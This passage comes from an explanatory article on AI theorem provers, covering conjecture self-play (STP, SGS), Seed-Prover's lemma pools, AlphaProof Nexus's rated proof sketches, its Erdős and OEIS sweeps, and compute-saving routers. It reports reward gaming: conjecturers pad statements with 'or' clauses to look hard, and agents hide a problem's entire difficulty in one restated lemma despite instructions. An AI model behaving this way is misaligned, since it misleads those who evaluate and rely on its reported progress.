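As the prover improves, conjectures that used to qualify become too easy, so the conjecturer has to propose harder ones. These generated conjectures give the prover far more successful proofs to learn from than a fixed dataset does. In a run with the proof assistant Isabelle, Dong and Ma stopped when the system had proved 11.4 percent of the dataset. Of the next 2.5 million attempts at the unproved statements, 131 were correct, or about one in 19,000. By contrast, the prover proved at least 47 percent of the generated conjectures.

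The main Lean run took 48 rounds, with 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. STP proved 28.5 percent of LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 machine-translated problems, compared with the previous best of 13.2 percent. On a separate set of competition problems, it solved 65 percent with 3,200 attempts per problem, about ten points more than an earlier prover from the same model family. It solved only 8 of 644 undergraduate Putnam problems, and newer provers solve far more. The conjectures account for part of the gain. When Dong and Ma retrained the final model, including the proofs of conjectures in the training data added 2 to 3 percent to its scores on the two outside benchmarks.

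STP's loop also wasted a good deal of compute. Dong and Ma checked 20 statements that STP had failed to prove and found that 13 were unprovable, for instance because an assumption was missing. If that small sample is typical, about a third of all attempts near the end of the run went to unprovable statements. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements half the time, and doing the same in STP would have removed some of them.

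### Hard, provable and useless

A conjecturer can exploit the difficulty reward by taking a provable statement and joining seven unrelated claims to it with "or". The result is still provable, but the prover has to find the one part worth proving. A prover that picked a part at random would succeed one time in eight, so the conjecture would look hard and promising.

Dong and Ma's system, STP, uses an "elegancy filter" that divides the length of the shortest proof found by the length of the statement and drops the fifth of conjectures with the lowest ratio. It also weights the remaining conjectures so that the mix resembles the unproved statements in the dataset, since a conjecturer rewarded for difficulty alone could settle on one topic. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures still tend to cluster on a few topics. According to Chen and Li's *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play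 Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026), Minimo's conjecturer produced longer and more complicated statements rather than deeper ones.

Some of the conjectures are odd. One of STP's samples, based on the theorem that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, is that the remainder is at most 1, although the theorem already implies that it is 0.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes SGS, a system that uses three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model: a conjecturer, a prover and a judge called the Guide. For each unsolved problem in a fixed set, the conjecturer writes a simpler lemma that might help with it, and the prover makes eight attempts at the problem and eight at the lemma. The Guide gives the lemma up to five points for relevance to the problem, up to two for a simple conclusion, and one for having no redundant assumptions. A lemma whose conclusion consists of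 many unrelated alternatives gets zero overall. The conjecturer's reward is this score multiplied by a difficulty score. Bailey and colleagues wrote the rubric after reading conjectures from a long test run, and it penalizes the flaws they saw, so the Guide's scores largely reflect their judgment of what makes a good conjecture.

The targets were 3,323 Lean problems that were hard for earlier provers. SGS ran for 200 rounds, and after 6.3 million generations it had solved more of them than a related 671-billion-parameter model solved with four attempts per problem. This comparison favors SGS, because the larger model made only about 13,300 attempts and was not trained on these problems. A comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems is more informative. SGS solved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 problems that this baseline never solved, but it had twice as many generations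 (8 million versus 4 million).

Bailey and colleagues also took the system apart:

| Version | Conjecturer sees a target | Conjecturer's reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Yes | Difficulty × Guide's score | Best; fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | Difficulty | Better than the baseline; fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen conjecturer | Yes | None, since it doesn't train | Between the baseline and "No Guide" |
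| No target | No | Difficulty | No better than the baseline |

The ceilings are extrapolations of how many targets each version would eventually solve. Their uncertainty is about 1.1 points, so the Guide's 1.6-point advantage is small, though the full system was ahead throughout. Without the Guide, more than 80 percent of the conjecturer's conclusions ended up as lists of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10 percent in the original problems. The conjecturer's conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length.

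### Is "provable half the time" a good target?

STP and SGS both target conjectures that the prover proves less than half the time. A natural rule of thumb is to aim for about half, where the outcome is most uncertain, and AlphaProof's category of "interesting" statements rests on a similar idea. STP's filter allows at most eight successes in 32 attempts, so a statement that its prover proves half the time has only about one chance in 290 of passing.

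SGS gives no difficulty reward to a conjecture that the prover never proves, and otherwise rewards it with the share of attempts that failed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the average reward from eight attempts is

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p

The expected reward is 0.50 for a statement the prover proves half the time, 0.65 for one it proves one time in four, and 0.29 for one it proves one time in twenty. The peak is close to one in four. This calculation leaves out a further rule that gives no reward to the easiest 30 percent of each batch. With 32 attempts per conjecture instead of eight, the same formula would peak at about one in ten, because the prover could fail more often and still find a proof. The ideal difficulty therefore depends on how much compute each conjecture gets.

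The ablations test more directly whether difficulty is a good proxy for usefulness. Two versions in the table received the same difficulty reward, but one wrote lemmas for particular unsolved problems, while the other was told to write an interesting theorem in a random area of mathematics. The second produced plenty of conjectures that were solvable but hard for the prover, yet training the prover on them led to no more solved targets than training without them. So a suitable success rate wasn't enough to make the conjectures useful, at least for this model and this set of problems. The unrelated conjectures may still have taught the prover something that would help on other problems, which the experiment didn't measure.

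A moderate success rate still seems necessary for training. The frozen conjecturer fell behind because its conjectures all soon became easy for the prover. Difficulty is a good basis for filtering conjectures but a poor one for ranking them.

### A pool of conjectures for one problem

ByteDance's Seed-Prover uses its conjectures to help build proofs, while STP and SGS use theirs as training material. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a "heavy" mode for olympiad problems that methods using less compute fail to solve. A proposer reads the problem and lists properties that might hold, without trying to solve it. For example, an unknown function might be increasing, periodic or injective (never taking the same value twice). Each call to the proposer produces 10 to 50 conjectures, and the calls continue until the pool reaches its target size, 5,000 by default.

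The prover then tries to prove or disprove every conjecture in the pool. Each gets the system's "light" budget, equivalent to 64 to 256 attempts at a complete proof, so 5,000 conjectures could take the equivalent of 320,000 to 1.28 million attempts before the main proof begins. Proved conjectures move to a lemma pool, and the proposer uses them to suggest more conjectures. After some days the pool holds several thousand lemmas. Seed-Prover discards those that a language model judges irrelevant and those with very short proofs. It ranks the rest by relevance, proof length and *proof rate* (the share of attempts that succeeded), and gives the top few hundred to the prover for the main theorem.

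Low proof rates count in a lemma's favor. The ByteDance team found that lemmas the prover rarely managed to prove were often crucial to the final proof. One of the problems that heavy mode solved, from the 2017 olympiad, suggests why. It asks for every function f on the real numbers that satisfies

f(f(x)f(y)) + f(x + y) = f(xy)

Apart from the function that is always zero, short arguments reduce the problem to the case f(0) = −1. Setting y = 0 then gives f(−f(x)) = −f(x) − 1, and using this identity twice gives f(−f(−f(x))) = f(x). If f is injective, it follows that −f(−f(x)) = x, which simplifies to f(x) = x − 1. That and its negative are the only other solutions. Everything here takes a line or two except the proof that f is injective. A prover that receives injectivity as a known fact has most of the work behind it, whereas f(0) = −1 saves it very little. (This is one way to solve the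 problem, and not necessarily Seed-Prover's.)

If the prover proves a lemma with probability p per attempt, having the lemma ready saves roughly 1/p attempts when the main proof needs it. The expected saving is therefore the chance that the proof needs the lemma, divided by p. It is the same for a lemma that takes 100 attempts on average and has a 1 percent chance of being needed as for one that takes two attempts and has a 50 percent chance. Difficulty matters only in combination with relevance, and SGS also combines the two when it computes its reward.

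Heavy mode also solved two problems from the 2025 olympiad, and Seed-Prover proved five of that year's six in total. Heavy mode had both the pool and several days of extra compute, so we can't tell from these results how much each contributed. ByteDance's later prover, *Seed-Prover 1.5*, relies on a model trained to turn an informal proof into a Lean sketch, so its lemmas can come from a plan for the whole proof.

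A much smaller number of conjectures can also help. *Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes just three lemmas when a direct proof fails, and uses 60 of its 260 attempts on them. Some are special cases that never appear in the final proof. To show that n² + an is even whenever a is odd, for example, the system might first prove it for a = 1 and a = 3. The paper argues that such lemmas help the model choose a strategy. If four strategies are equally likely and only one works, identifying the right one makes the next attempt four times as likely to succeed. With small models, the system solved 88.1 percent of a standard competition set but only 25 Putnam problems. Seed-Prover solved more than half of the Putnam set, but its model and budget differ too much to attribute the gap to the number of lemmas.

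### Worth and difficulty

Mathematicians' more basic objection to these scores is that a theorem's worth has little to do with how hard it is to prove. The statement that some arbitrary 600-digit number has a divisor in a certain range may be extremely hard to prove and interest no one. The proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines, and the result matters throughout number theory.

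*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) traces the difficulty of proposing interesting conjectures to the lack of a clear objective function in mathematics. Rewarding a program for reaching something new works for exploring a maze, but most new mathematical statements aren't interesting. Jiang and colleagues add that a checked proof isn't necessarily a new contribution. King lists identifying questions that are important "rather than merely tractable" among the things people still do better.

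One reply is that a training exercise doesn't need to be valuable in itself. That seems right, and it answers the objection for STP and SGS, whose conjectures exist to improve a prover. The objection still applies to a program meant to do what Lenat wanted from AM, because the conjectures are its intended output.

Another reply is to measure a theorem by what it helps the prover prove next. Chen and Li treat statements as points in a network and link two of them only if every prover of a given kind does about equally well on both. They prove that if enough links lead out of every finite group of statements, a conjecturer that follows links at random lets the prover's stock of theorems grow exponentially with the number of rounds. But these theorems could all be increasingly complicated arithmetic. They therefore propose counting the statements within a few links of something the prover can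 already prove, which favors a prover whose theorems are spread over several areas. This is a better measure than difficulty, and it resembles Dalmatian in rewarding what a new statement adds to the old ones. Still, the links are based on how well provers perform, and two statements can be equally easy for a machine even if only one of them matters to mathematics.

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) proposes that a program learn what counts as interesting instead of following fixed rules like AM's. The program then needs a signal to learn from. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* suggests starting with a simple and natural class of problems and rewarding the program for how well it handles them. SGS already works roughly this way, rewarding lemmas for their relevance to 3,323 chosen targets. Bailey and colleagues took those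 targets from a large collection of school to undergraduate exercises, which they filtered for difficulty and provability but not importance.

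## AlphaProof Nexus: ranking partial proofs and sweeping 353 open problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus works on open problems that mathematicians have already published, so it doesn't need to score new conjectures, but it does have to score unfinished proofs. After a day on one theorem, the system may have hundreds of incomplete proof sketches and must decide which to work on next. George Tsoukalas and colleagues describe the system in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (May 2026).

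The team built four versions, called agents A to D. Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the Lean code in all of them.

| Agent | Can call AlphaProof | Shares a population of sketches |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes |

Agent A runs several independent subagents on the same Lean file. Each subagent works in *episodes*. An episode is one conversation in which the model edits the file and Lean reports any errors after every edit. After each episode, a separate checker confirms that the model hasn't altered the theorem or added axioms. If the file passes but still has gaps, the subagent writes what it learned in a comment and starts the next episode from there. If the file fails, the subagent goes back to the previous version. As soon as one subagent has a complete proof, the software stops the others.

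A subagent of agent A always continues its own latest file, so it never has to compare sketches. Agent B works the same way, except that its subagents can also send open goals to AlphaProof. In agents C and D, the subagents store their sketches in a shared database and can continue one another's work, so these agents need a way to choose which sketch to continue.

### Why pass or fail is not enough

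Agent D borrows several components from AlphaEvolve, an earlier Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs. AlphaEvolve can score a program, for instance by timing it, and it builds on the programs with the best scores. Lean only checks whether a proof sketch compiles and whether any gaps remain. Until the problem is solved, every sketch in the database compiles but is incomplete, so these checks can't distinguish a sketch that lacks one routine inequality from one that has barely started.

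Agent D therefore uses a language model to rank its sketches. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a cheaper model, reads and ranks seven at a time. Its prompt gives the most weight to the overall strategy and penalizes reliance on brute-force computation. The quality of the gaps comes second: a gap may cover a standard technical step but not the main idea of the proof. The prompt also instructs the model not to mark a sketch down just because AlphaProof failed to close its gaps.

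### One round of agent D

Each round of the search has five steps:

1. The controlling program picks a parent sketch from the database, along with two other sketches for inspiration.
2. It writes a prompt containing the problem, the parent sketch with its plan in words, and AlphaProof's results on the other two. At random, it adds an instruction such as to break up the open goals or to try a completely new approach.
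3. Gemini 3.1 Pro revises the parent sketch in an episode of at most 90 edits and five calls to AlphaProof.
4. The program sends any goals that are still open to AlphaProof, which tries to prove or disprove each one.
5. If gaps remain, the new sketch goes into the database, and the raters start comparing it with the others.

Ten subagents go through these steps at the same time, while the raters work in the background.

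AlphaProof gets a small budget here, typically 400 simulations per goal, compared with 250 for its first attempt at a training problem and a cap of 16,000 during training. The team also left out test-time reinforcement learning because it preferred to use the compute for the language model. A sketch's rating guides Gemini's episodes but doesn't change AlphaProof's budget for each goal.

Subagents often reach the same subgoal by different routes. To avoid some of this duplicate work, the program caches AlphaProof's proofs and disproofs under a fingerprint of the exact Lean goal, including its assumptions, and reuses the result if that goal appears in another sketch. A cached disproof rules out every plan that needs the goal.

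### From rankings to ratings

Each rater sees only seven sketches, so the program has to combine many small rankings into one scale. Tsoukalas and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each sketch s a hidden strength λₛ. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best sketch, then the best of those left, and so on, and the chance of picking a sketch is its share of the total strength still in play. For a ranking of P sketches from s₁ (best) to s_P (worst), the probability is the product, over every position i, of

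λ(sᵢ) / (λ(sᵢ) + λ(sᵢ₊₁) + … + λ(s_P))

For example, three sketches with strengths 4, 2 and 1 would rank in that order with probability 4/7 × 2/3, or about 38 percent.

The program knows the rankings and has to work backward to the strengths. It starts with a broad assumption about each strength (a gamma distribution whose rate is itself uncertain), so a few comparisons can move an estimate a long way. It then draws 1,000 values of each strength that fit the rankings so far and averages them. The average, λ̄ₛ, gives the sketch's rating on the scale that chess players know as Elo:

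Eloₛ = 1200 + 400 log₁₀ λ̄ₛ

A sketch with a 400-point lead over another has ten times its strength, meaning the odds are ten to one that a rater would rank it higher.

The program also decides how to spend compute when it chooses which seven sketches to compare. For each of the seven picks, it draws a random strength for every sketch from the range that still seems plausible, then selects the sketch with the highest draw. It replaces any duplicates with the sketches whose strengths are most uncertain. Most comparisons therefore involve sketches that might be the best. This makes sense under the theory of the value of computation, because ranking the weakest sketches more accurately would rarely change which sketch gets the next episode.

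### Choosing the sketch to extend

To pick a parent, the program keeps the 64 sketches with the highest ratings and rescales those ratings to a number q between 0 and 1. It then selects the sketch with the highest value of

q + c√N / (v + 1)

where v is the number of times the program has already picked this sketch, N is the total number of picks among the 64, and c is 0.2. This rule is a form of P-UCB, short for "predictor plus upper confidence bound". The q term favors sketches that the raters like, and the other term is a bonus for sketches that have had few chances.

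Suppose for simplicity that the pool holds only three sketches and the program has made 36 picks.

| Sketch | q | Picks so far | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rated | 1.0 | 27 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 9 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Lowest rated, just added | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The program picks the new sketch despite its lower rating. That pick cuts the sketch's bonus by about half, to 0.61, so the program picks the highest-rated sketch next.

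With c at 0.2, the bonus favors new sketches. Once the total passes 36 picks, a sketch that has never been picked ranks above any sketch picked five or more times, whatever their ratings. Ratings therefore matter most in deciding which sketches make the top 64. Only those sketches can get an episode, and a new one among them will probably get one soon. The team chose both 0.2 and 64 by observing what worked. The formula doesn't account for compute, so it treats a long episode on a large file like a short one.

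### Problem 125: splitting a lemma that failed

The paper illustrates agent D with problem 125 from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. Let A be the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the set whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. In the version the agent solved, the question is whether the sums a + b, with a in A and b in B, have positive lower density. This means that, for all large enough N, the sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N. Agent D proved that their lower density is zero.

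The argument uses a power of 3 and a power of 4 that are nearly equal, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The last five base-3 digits of a contribute at most 121, and the last four base-4 digits of b contribute at most 85. Their sum is at most 206, so the end of each block of 243 numbers is left empty. Because 243 and 256 differ, the blocks gradually fall out of alignment, so the argument needs closer powers at larger scales. The density of the sums therefore drops by at least 1 percent between one scale and some larger one, and repeating the step drives it toward zero.

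In the paper's illustration, the agent starts with a file containing a single gap and a prompt showing earlier attempts with their Elo ratings. It writes a plan and sends the steps to AlphaProof. When AlphaProof fails to prove a lemma, the agent keeps the plan and breaks the lemma into smaller ones, until a final check closes all six remaining goals.

The finished proof suggests one possible split, though the agent may have used a different one. The lemma that the density drops by 1 percent rests on three facts: close enough powers exist, the low digits contribute no more than the stated amounts, and these limits leave too few possible sums. Each fact is a more realistic target for a search of 400 simulations than the whole lemma. AlphaProof's training scheduler gave a statement a larger budget after a failure, whereas Agent D keeps AlphaProof's budget the same and breaks the statement into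 smaller ones.

### The two sweeps

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran agent D on all 353 Erdős problems that had a Lean statement in the Formal Conjectures benchmark in early February 2026. Contributors to the benchmark had formalized only some of the more than 1,200 problems on the Erdős Problems website, which Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge favors problems that are easy to state in Lean. The search on each problem stopped after 3,000 episodes if agent D hadn't settled it.

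Agent D solved nine of the 353 open problems, or 2.5 percent. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* compares this with mathematician Terence Tao's earlier estimate that AI succeeds on 1 to 2 percent of Erdős problems.

The nine solutions belong to seven numbered problems and vary in importance. Two answer questions within problem 12, which Erdős and András Sárközy posed in 1970 and on which several mathematicians had made partial progress. The answer to one question implies the answer to the other, but Formal Conjectures lists them separately, so agent D ran a full search on each. Its software has no step that checks for such connections between problems.

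The agent also solved a problem about the van der Waerden number W(k), the smallest N for which every coloring of 1 to N in two colors contains k evenly spaced numbers of the same color. It proved that W(k + 1) is at least W(k) + k, with an argument that takes two paragraphs in ordinary prose. An internal OpenAI model independently found the result for problem 846. That result also follows from earlier work by three mathematicians, according to a discussion on the website. A problem may be listed as open only because few people have tried it.

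Two of the seven problems were also misformalized. The Lean version of problem 741 used natural density, which exists only if the share of numbers up to N that belong to the set approaches a limit as N grows. Agent D disproved that version. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, observed that Erdős probably meant upper density, which always exists, and the agent then proved the corrected statement. Problem 125 was the other misformalized problem. The team's released proof shows that the lower density is zero but leaves open whether the upper density is also zero. Two in seven is a high share, perhaps because a mistake in a statement often makes it easier to settle.

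The other sweep covered 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini had selected 500, but a Lean upgrade broke eight of them. Agent D resolved 44 of the 492, or 9 percent. According to *OEIS Open*, people reviewed all 44 and found no misformalizations. The public repository contains only 38 of the proofs.

### What a solution costs

The paper's abstract puts the cost of the Erdős results at a few hundred dollars per problem. That figure applies to the problems agent D solved. The paper says the figure leaves out the full cost of discovery, because the team also paid for searches on the other 344 problems, and finding out which problems were tractable took a large amount of compute.

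The paper doesn't report the total cost. If every attempt cost $300, the 353 attempts would cost $105,900, or about $11,800 for each of the nine solutions. This is the threshold c/p for a single attempt, where c is $300 and p is 9/353. For someone with the same list and no idea which problems were solvable, running agent D on it would be worthwhile only if a solution were worth more than about $11,800 on average.

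The assumption is probably too low. A successful search stops when it finds a proof, while a failed one continues to the limit of 3,000 episodes. The paper's cost figures also exclude AlphaProof, which cost about $60 per problem. Adding that to every attempt would raise the estimate to $14,100 per solution.

Two later benchmarks set a spending cap in advance, so their totals are easier to bound. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems up to $300 for each of 68 open Erdős problems, which Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two (3 percent). *OEIS Open* set a cap of $50 per attempt on the OEIS conjectures, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them at an average of $10 per success. The table assumes that every failed attempt, and both successes on FrontierMath Erdős, used the whole allowance.

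| Sweep | Attempts | Solved | Cost per attempt | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent D, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | $300 (assumed) | $11,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | $300 at most | $10,200 at most |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OEIS conjectures | 492 | 147 | $10 if solved, $50 at most if not | $127 at most |

Even on the OEIS list, where Claude succeeded in almost a third of its attempts, counting the failures could make each solution about thirteen times as expensive as the $10 average, which covers only resolved conjectures. The AlphaProof Nexus team told *OEIS Open*'s author that its resolved conjectures also cost about $10 each on average. AlphaProof Nexus resolved 44 conjectures and Claude resolved 147, so failures presumably added more to AlphaProof Nexus's cost per solution, unless it spent much less on them.

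Adamczewski and Bloom cite Tao's complaint that reports of AI successes on open problems usually omit the number of failures. Tsoukalas and colleagues published that number for their sweep, and this estimate would be impossible without it.

### The simple agent catches up

The team chose agent D for the sweep because, at the time, simple loops like agent A did poorly on competition problems. Afterward, the team tested all four agents on the nine solved problems. It gave agents C and D ten runs per problem, each with ten subagents. For agents A and B, it ran 100 independent subagents per problem and divided them into ten groups of ten. The table shows how many of the ten runs or groups produced a proof.

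| Problem | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 12(ii) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 26 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 125 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 138 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 152 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 741(i) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 741(ii) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 846 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Agent A solved all nine problems. Agent D was two to five times cheaper than A and B on problems 125 and 138, but about half as cost-efficient on the others. Ratings and shared sketches therefore seem to have saved money on those two problems and wasted it on the rest, which a subagent working alone would have solved anyway.

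The comparison favors agent D because it covers only the nine problems that D had solved. Agent A might have solved some of the 344 that D missed, but nobody ran it on them. The evidence for D's advantage is also weak. On problem 125, D succeeded five times and A once, which could be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for problem 152, where A succeeded eight times and D once.

Problem 152 also shows how much a sweep's results depend on chance. Agent D solved it in only one run out of ten, so it was lucky to solve it in the original search. Judging by the table, one new run of D on each of the nine problems would solve about seven. The collection probably contains other problems that D can solve one time in ten, and most of those would still be on the unsolved list.

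The shared population did little by itself. Agent C did worse than A on seven of the nine problems and never solved 125, the only problem that D solved more often than A did. One possible reason is that AlphaProof's results show the raters and the next subagent which gaps are false and which are easy, and without them the ratings rest on appearance alone. The team also tried agent D with a single subagent that drew its sketches from the database, but it did worse than the basic setup. They concluded that the database helps only by letting parallel subagents coordinate.

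AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine, using about 64 TPU-hours on each. Agent A also solved none when the team replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with either of two smaller Gemini models, even with 100 attempts and a limit of 24 hours. Screening problems with one of these cheaper systems, and running a more expensive one only on those already proved, would therefore have excluded all nine.

The team attributes agent A's success to better language models and feedback from Lean, and expects agent D's remaining advantage to shrink. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports a later comparison on six of these problems, but it doesn't settle whether that advantage has shrunk. The h1 prover solved five of the six, but all its attempts at problem 125, where agent D had its clearest lead, ran into Lean timeouts. The 147 conjectures in *OEIS Open* came from a simple loop,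 but its language model was about three months newer than agent D's, so the loop itself may not explain the result.

### One lemma that holds all the difficulty

Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the agents' main failure was moving the whole difficulty of a problem into one helper lemma. The sketch looked like progress, with definitions, several proved steps and a main theorem that followed correctly from the lemmas. But the one unproved lemma restated the original problem.

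In problem 125, for example, an agent could propose the lemma that, for any ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large N for which fewer than εN of the numbers up to N have the form a + b. The theorem would follow in a line or two, because the lemma is the theorem with the definition of lower density written out.

Agents did this despite instructions not to. The prompt for agent D's subagents forbids using one placeholder for a goal that takes several steps of reasoning, and the raters' prompt lists circular reasoning as a serious flaw. ByteDance's team evidently met the same problem, since the rubric for checking sketches in *Seed-Prover 1.5* rejects "Proof by Delegation", in which the main theorem merely calls a lemma with the same goal. The rubric also rejects any lemma that restates the whole theorem without simplifying it.

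A program can easily detect a lemma that copies the theorem word for word, but a paraphrase is harder to catch. One could ask the prover to derive the lemma from the theorem, since a restatement should follow easily in both directions. However, that test would also reject good reformulations, because mathematicians often replace a problem with an equivalent one that is easier to attack. Lean can't determine whether the new version is easier, which is what distinguishes a good reformulation from a mere paraphrase.

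This makes any score based on counting unreliable. Suppose a plan has ten lemmas. Nine are routine, each with a 95 percent chance of being proved, and the tenth restates the theorem and has a 2 percent chance. If the chances are independent, the plan starts with a 1.3 percent chance of success. Once the system proves the nine routine lemmas, 90 percent of the lemmas are done, but the chance of success has risen only to 2 percent. Counting gaps is worse, because a sketch with only this gap would rank above one with six manageable gaps. A useful score has to estimate how hard the remaining goals are, which makes it a value function.

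Agent D's Elo ratings are an attempt at such an estimate, with the advantage that the raters read the gaps instead of counting them. The raters can still overrate a partial proof if one of its gaps is a well-disguised restatement of the problem. They are also weaker than the model whose work they judge, and the search keeps extending the partial proofs they prefer.

Each rating also comes only from comparisons with other sketches of the same problem, a limit that better raters wouldn't remove. If every sketch hides the difficulty in one lemma, the best-written sketch will still get the highest rating. A rating of 1,600 on problem 125 can't be compared with 1,600 on problem 138, and a rise in the top rating doesn't mean a proof is closer. The ratings can therefore help agent D choose which sketch to extend, but not which problem should get more compute or when to give up. The limit of 3,000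 episodes is the same for every problem.

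## Learning when to abandon a proof attempt

Many provers cap the number of attempts at each lemma, much as agent D caps its episodes on each problem. A fixed cap wastes attempts on lemmas that are false or far beyond the prover, and stops too early on lemmas that need only a little more work. In *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (June 2026), Kári Rögnvaldsson and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained a small statistical model to distinguish these two kinds of lemma using the failed attempts.

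Their agent works on one *breakdown* of a theorem at a time, meaning a list of lemmas and a plan for combining them:

1. A general-purpose language model solves the problem in ordinary prose and splits the solution into lemmas.
2. A second model translates the lemmas into Lean.
3. A prover model tries to derive the theorem, taking the lemmas for granted.
4. If that works, the prover tries to prove each lemma that the derivation uses.

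The derivation in step 3 and each lemma in step 4 are separate *targets*. If the prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, fails on its first attempt at a target, it always makes a second. After the second failure and every later one, a component called the router decides whether to try again. If the router decides to stop, the agent discards the whole breakdown, including any lemmas it has already proved, and starts a new one. After eight breakdowns, the agent gives up on the theorem.

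### Pricing one more attempt

The router estimates the chance q̂ that the next attempt will succeed and the number of tokens ĉ (small chunks of text) that the prover will write. It makes the attempt if

q̂ − λĉ > 0

where λ is a price per token that the operator sets. This is the formula pR − c from the first section divided by R, so a low λ means that a proof is worth a lot of compute.

The estimate ĉ is just the average length of the earlier attempts at the same target. For q̂, the router uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with three inputs:

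- *Proof similarity* measures how alike the failed proofs are, ignoring variable names, comments and spacing.
- *Error diversity* is the number of different Lean error messages divided by the total number of errors.
- The *attempt count* m enters as 1/m, so early failures lower the estimate much more than late ones.

The best sign that a proof attempt is worth continuing is a series of similar proofs with varied errors. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues suggest that similar proofs mean the prover has settled on a strategy, and varied errors mean it is getting details wrong. If the same error keeps recurring, the prover is probably stuck.

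Of the three inputs, error diversity has the most weight. When all three are average, the published coefficients give the next attempt a 0.8 percent chance of success. That chance rises to 2.1 percent if error diversity is one standard deviation higher and falls to 0.3 percent if it is one standard deviation lower. If an attempt takes 20,000 tokens and λ is 2 × 10⁻⁷, the chance must be above 0.4 percent to justify another attempt. The router would therefore continue with the average target and stop on the one with a 0.3 percent chance, whose errors are more repetitive.

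The rule looks only one step ahead and gives every target the same value. Suppose a breakdown has ten lemmas and the prover has proved nine. Proving the tenth would complete the theorem, but the router requires the same chance of success per token as it did for the first. The rule also leaves out the compute that the agent would need to get equally far with a new breakdown. A better rule would accept a lower chance per token when few lemmas remain.

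### What the router saved

PutnamBench is a collection of Lean problems from the Putnam competition. The team used 85 that a larger version of the same prover had reportedly solved, and randomly split them into 42 for training the router and 43 for testing it. The baseline was the same agent with a fixed cap on attempts per target. The team varied the cap from 1 to 64, varied λ for the router, and compared the resulting curves of compute against solve rate.

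Averaged over the curve, the router needed 28.9 percent less compute for the same solve rate. (The group's web page for the paper gives 25.8 percent, perhaps from another version.) Compute is measured as the number of model parameters multiplied by the number of tokens written. At one point on the curve, the baseline solved 44.0 percent of the problems with 28.5 million units of compute, and the router solved 43.6 percent with 20.4 million.

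The paper also reports a 7.9 percent improvement in accuracy with equal compute, without specifying whether this means percentage points. The gain is probably relative, because the baseline solved 41.8 percent with 22.3 million units, only 1.8 points less than the router solved with 20.4 million. A relative gain of 7.9 percent on a solve rate of 42 percent would be about three points, or one to two of the 43 test problems.

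The team also varied what the router knew about each target.

| Information used to estimate the chance of success | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Attempt count | 13.1% |
| Attempt count and proof similarity | 19.7% |
| Attempt count and error diversity | 20.3% |
| All three inputs | 28.9% |
| Attempt count and true success rate, with random errors of about 5 points | 28.2% |
| Attempt count and true success rate | 62.0% |

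When q̂ is based only on the attempt count, it is the same for any two targets at the same stage, so only the length of their attempts can distinguish them. Almost half of the saving therefore seems to come from giving up sooner on targets with long attempts. Knowing the true success rate would more than double the saving, but random errors of five percentage points would eliminate the extra saving. Typical success rates are below 1 percent, so errors that large make it impossible to tell promising targets from hopeless ones.

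The test set has only 43 problems, so each one counts for 2.3 percentage points. The team averaged over 64 random orderings of the attempts, which evens out luck in the order but not in the choice of problems. The experiment covers only one prover and one kind of mathematics. It is good evidence that failed attempts contain usable information, but the exact saving could easily differ on another set of problems.

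Every theorem in the test also had a known proof. In a sweep like agent D's, most problems are out of reach, so stopping early could save more compute, but a router trained only on solvable problems might misjudge the others.

A better model may save more compute than a better stopping rule. On the full set of 85 problems, the larger prover wrote whole proofs without breaking the problems down and solved 40 percent with 8.15 million units per problem. The smaller prover with the router needed 15.7 million units per problem, nearly twice as much, to solve 41.6 percent of the test set. The comparison favors the larger prover because the team chose the problems from its successes, but the difference in compute is still large.

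### A specialist for each goal

The ETH Zurich router can only continue or restart. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues propose adding other actions, such as switching to a stronger model, and picking the one with the highest q̂ − λĉ, but they didn't test this. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with more actions to choose from. In program verification, the theorem states that a piece of software meets its specification. Proving it typically involves many routine goals and a few hard ones, so giving every goal the same compute budget is especially wasteful.

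Their system, CoCo-Prover, has a language model as its router. The router picks a group of related goals and sends it to one of four specialists:

- an automation routine in Lean, which makes no calls to a language model;
- a proof writer;
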